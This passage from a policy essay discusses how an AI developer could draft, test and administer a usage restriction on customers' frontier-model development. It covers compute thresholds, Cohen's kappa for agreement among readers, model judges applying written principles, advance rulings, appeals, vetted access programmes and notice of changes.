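| Safety researcher's 200 tiny models | permitted | whether they are test runs, if a leading laboratory commissioned the study |
| Chip start-up's accelerator | unclear | whether the chip is "for" a covered model when its buyers decide what to train |
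| Non-profit's open-weight model | probably permitted | why the non-profit chose that size, and how much training it will add later |
| Leading laboratory's sales records | permitted | none, unless the laboratory reuses the script on pretraining data |

The university group's model needs less than an eight-hundredth of the compute that the safe harbour allows, so the group doesn't need a lawyer.

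The chip start-up's case stays unclear because the developer hasn't decided how much it worries about chips. A clear rule could restrict chip design only when a buyer has ordered the chip for a covered model, which would exempt most start-ups. Another could restrict the design of every chip above a certain speed, which would catch companies that sell mainly to hospitals or weather services.

The restriction fairly clearly doesn't cover the non-profit, though that may be the wrong result. Its pretraining takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so it can use another 3.7 × 10²⁴ on later training before it reaches the limit of 10²⁵. If it chose the size of the project because of its budget, the anti-abuse provision doesn't apply. A developer that still wanted to restrict the project, because anyone could use the finished weights, could lower the limit to 10²⁴, but that would also cover many less ambitious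 projects.

### Measuring whether readers agree

Before publishing the clause, a developer could test it on engineers, as Diver suggested for regulations, and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two engineers each read the same 100 sample requests, each marks 30 as prohibited, and they agree on 80. If each had picked 30 at random, they would still have agreed on about 58.

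| | Second reader: prohibited | Second reader: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: prohibited | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reader: permitted | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If both had marked their 30 requests at random, they would still have agreed fairly often. Both would have marked a request as prohibited 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and as permitted 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, which makes 58%. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this chance agreement:

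κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The engineers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Of the 40 requests that at least one engineer considered prohibited, they agreed on only 20. A customer would reasonably want more agreement than this before spending nine months on a project.

The correction matters most when prohibited requests are rare. If each engineer had marked only ten requests as prohibited and they had again agreed on 80, they would have marked none of the same requests as prohibited. Chance agreement would have been 82%, making kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

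A high kappa shows that readers agree with each other, but they may agree on a reading the developer didn't intend. The developer also has to choose hard cases, because readers will agree on easy ones, such as whether writing a recipe counts as frontier development, even if the clause is vague.

### How consistently do models apply written rules?

Language models can do some of this reading cheaply. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and turned them into rules. They then asked five openly available models to judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied.

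For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations. Because a single dissenter counted as disagreement, these figures are somewhat higher than a comparison of two judges would give. Most of the rules were also far vaguer than a ban on preparing pretraining data, and none was written to test compliance.

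He and colleagues then had a program rewrite five of the most disputed rules. To score each version, they had one model read it in 12 ways based on methods that US judges use to interpret statutes. The score was 0 if all the readings gave the same answer and 1 if they split evenly. Averaged over 5,000 conversations, the rewritten rules scored between 72% and 95% lower than the originals. A rule that responses must "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413, roughly the score when one of the 12 readings disagrees with the rest. The new version, which required responses to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033.

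This is encouraging, but the new wording looks about as vague as the old to a human reader, so agreement among one model's readings is weak evidence that customers would agree. Rewriting can also change a rule's meaning. One revision replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a ban on promoting or condoning it, which is easier to check but requires less. Seven people checked the rewritten rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the versions finally chosen. He and colleagues acknowledged that consistent answers may still differ from what the rule-maker intended. A developer could use such a program to find weak wording, then test the improved draft on engineers.

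In the experiment, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average when they were not told how to interpret the rules. A model that labels examples for a developer's classifier may therefore apply a ban more broadly than the drafter meant. Asking all the models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement, though some methods worked much better than others, depending on the rule. The sample clause could include an instruction to read the listed activities narrowly and treat doubtful cases as permitted. This would permit doubtful uses by some rivals, but also by the chip start-up.

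He and colleagues also discuss research by Buyl and colleagues (2025), who warned that people and models may arbitrarily use the discretion such principles leave them, and that models may fail to copy how people use it. A developer should therefore compare its classifier's decisions with its human readers' decisions, as well as comparing the readers with each other.

### Examples and advance rulings

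The sample requests that readers disagree about are the best ones to publish, along with the developer's answers. Pairs of similar requests with different answers are especially useful. For instance, the developer could permit a university group to ask why training barely speeds up on four chips, and prohibit a laboratory from asking the same question about a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone trying to evade the restriction would learn little from this pair, because the answer depends on a fact that the request doesn't contain. Anthropic has published examples of restricted frontier work but none of permitted work that is nearly restricted.

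No list of examples will cover every project, so a customer may want an answer about its own. US exporters can already get such answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers many US export controls. BIS will tell a company how the control list classifies its product. The company normally has to recommend a classification and justify it from the product's technical specifications, which saves officials some work. BIS also gives advisory opinions on whether a particular sale needs a licence and is likely to get one.

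BIS has 14 days to answer a classification request and 30 days to give an advisory opinion. A favourable opinion doesn't oblige BIS to grant a licence later. BIS publishes a selection of the opinions, some with identifying details removed. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* includes one from September 2023 on the meaning of "gene".

In January 2025 BIS created a procedure very similar to an advance ruling on whether a model was at the frontier. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that a new export control did not cover a model because its training had used less compute than was needed to match the most advanced published model. The control applied to model weights and was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*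 (2026), so the procedure was probably never seriously tested.

Financial firms have a looser arrangement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. A firm describes its plan and asks for a no-action letter, in which the SEC's staff say they would not recommend enforcement on those facts. The staff sometimes let other firms in very similar circumstances rely on the letter. But they can change their position, and their letters have no legal force, according to the SEC's *Division of Investment Management* (2025).

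An agency can also stop answering. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a shareholder's proposal out of the papers for a shareholder meeting. In November 2025 the staff stopped assessing most of these requests, but would still send a letter of no objection if a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. In August 2026 the staff ended that service too, to concentrate on other filings, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

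An AI developer could make a firmer promise than either agency, because it can bind itself by contract. A customer would describe the planned activity, compute and purpose, without submitting any code, and propose an answer. The developer would reply within 14 days and promise not to suspend the account over that project for a year, provided the customer's description was true. If the restriction affects as few organizations as Anthropic first estimated, the workload should be manageable.

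The main drawback is that a start-up would have to describe its plans to a possible rival. An outside law firm could review the application and pass on only the result, but this would add cost and some delay. Even if the approval mentioned in Anthropic's commercial terms is available for competing products, the terms don't guarantee a reply or set a deadline for one.

### Reasons and appeals

Anthropic does more after a block, but its explanations can be very brief. In the sample explanation in its guide, Claude declined a cybersecurity request "because it could enable cyber harm", which adds almost nothing to the category's name. Customers also have to watch for later effects, because once a conversation has switched models, the API may send further questions in it straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those answers identify the model but don't repeat the refusal notice.

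The developer could write a better notice under the sample clause by naming the listed activity and asking for the missing fact. It might tell the customer that the request seems to concern training on several chips, which it permits for models below 10²⁵ operations, and ask them to declare the planned size. An honest university group could resolve the problem in a minute. An evader could lie, but a false declaration is much better evidence of a deliberate breach than a request about training code.

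A banned customer needs someone to review the decision. Anthropic lets banned users appeal through a form, and its Safeguards team reviews the appeals. That team also designs the detection systems and enforces the rules, so it is reviewing its own work.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number appealed. These figures cover bans of every kind and don't show how many involved competitors. The low rate could mean Anthropic makes few mistakes or its reviewers rarely admit them. An outside reviewer could find out which by reassessing a few hundred of the rejected appeals.

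Under OpenAI's business contract of May 2025, the parties try to settle a dispute informally for up to 60 days before going to arbitration. That is far too slow for a start-up whose product has stopped working. A developer could instead pay an independent lawyer and an engineer to decide appeals about the competition restriction within ten working days, and let the customer keep using a less capable model in the meantime. Meta has bound itself to outside decisions through its Oversight Board, though a panel for a few dozen business disputes could be much smaller.

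### Vetted access and warning of changes

Some researchers will need a blocked capability regularly, and appealing separately for each request would be impractical. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers a working alternative in cybersecurity, with three levels of access and a list of permitted work for each.

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
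- Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission. The target is two weeks, but reviews are currently taking longer.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no deadline.

The programme is unusually specific about the evidence applicants need. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed general reasons for refusal, such as a risk that someone could compel the organization to share its access. OpenAI runs a similar programme and limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber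 model to verified defenders in April, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

A programme for AI research could ask for the planned compute, the source of funding and a commitment to publish. It would help safety researchers whose requests look like a rival's. But Anthropic competes with many more of the likely applicants in AI research than in cybersecurity, so it would need to publish its criteria and let an outsider review refusals. Approval is also risky to rely on for a three-year project, because Anthropic reserves the right to end any such programme, or a customer's access to it, with "notice, if any," as the programme's own terms specify.

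Customers also need warning when the restriction changes, including when Anthropic edits the support page that describes the frontier category. OpenAI's contract offers a useful example, requiring OpenAI to notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract with 30 days' notice. This clause would arguably cover a new filter that blocked a customer's main use of the model.

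Anthropic could post a dated warning on a support page before adding an activity to the frontier category. It gave similar notice in October 2026, when it announced about ten weeks ahead that Defense Access would require stronger login security from 15 December. An emergency exception would let Anthropic block a newly discovered danger at once, if it announced the block the same day and set a date when the block would expire unless it had gone through the normal review by then.
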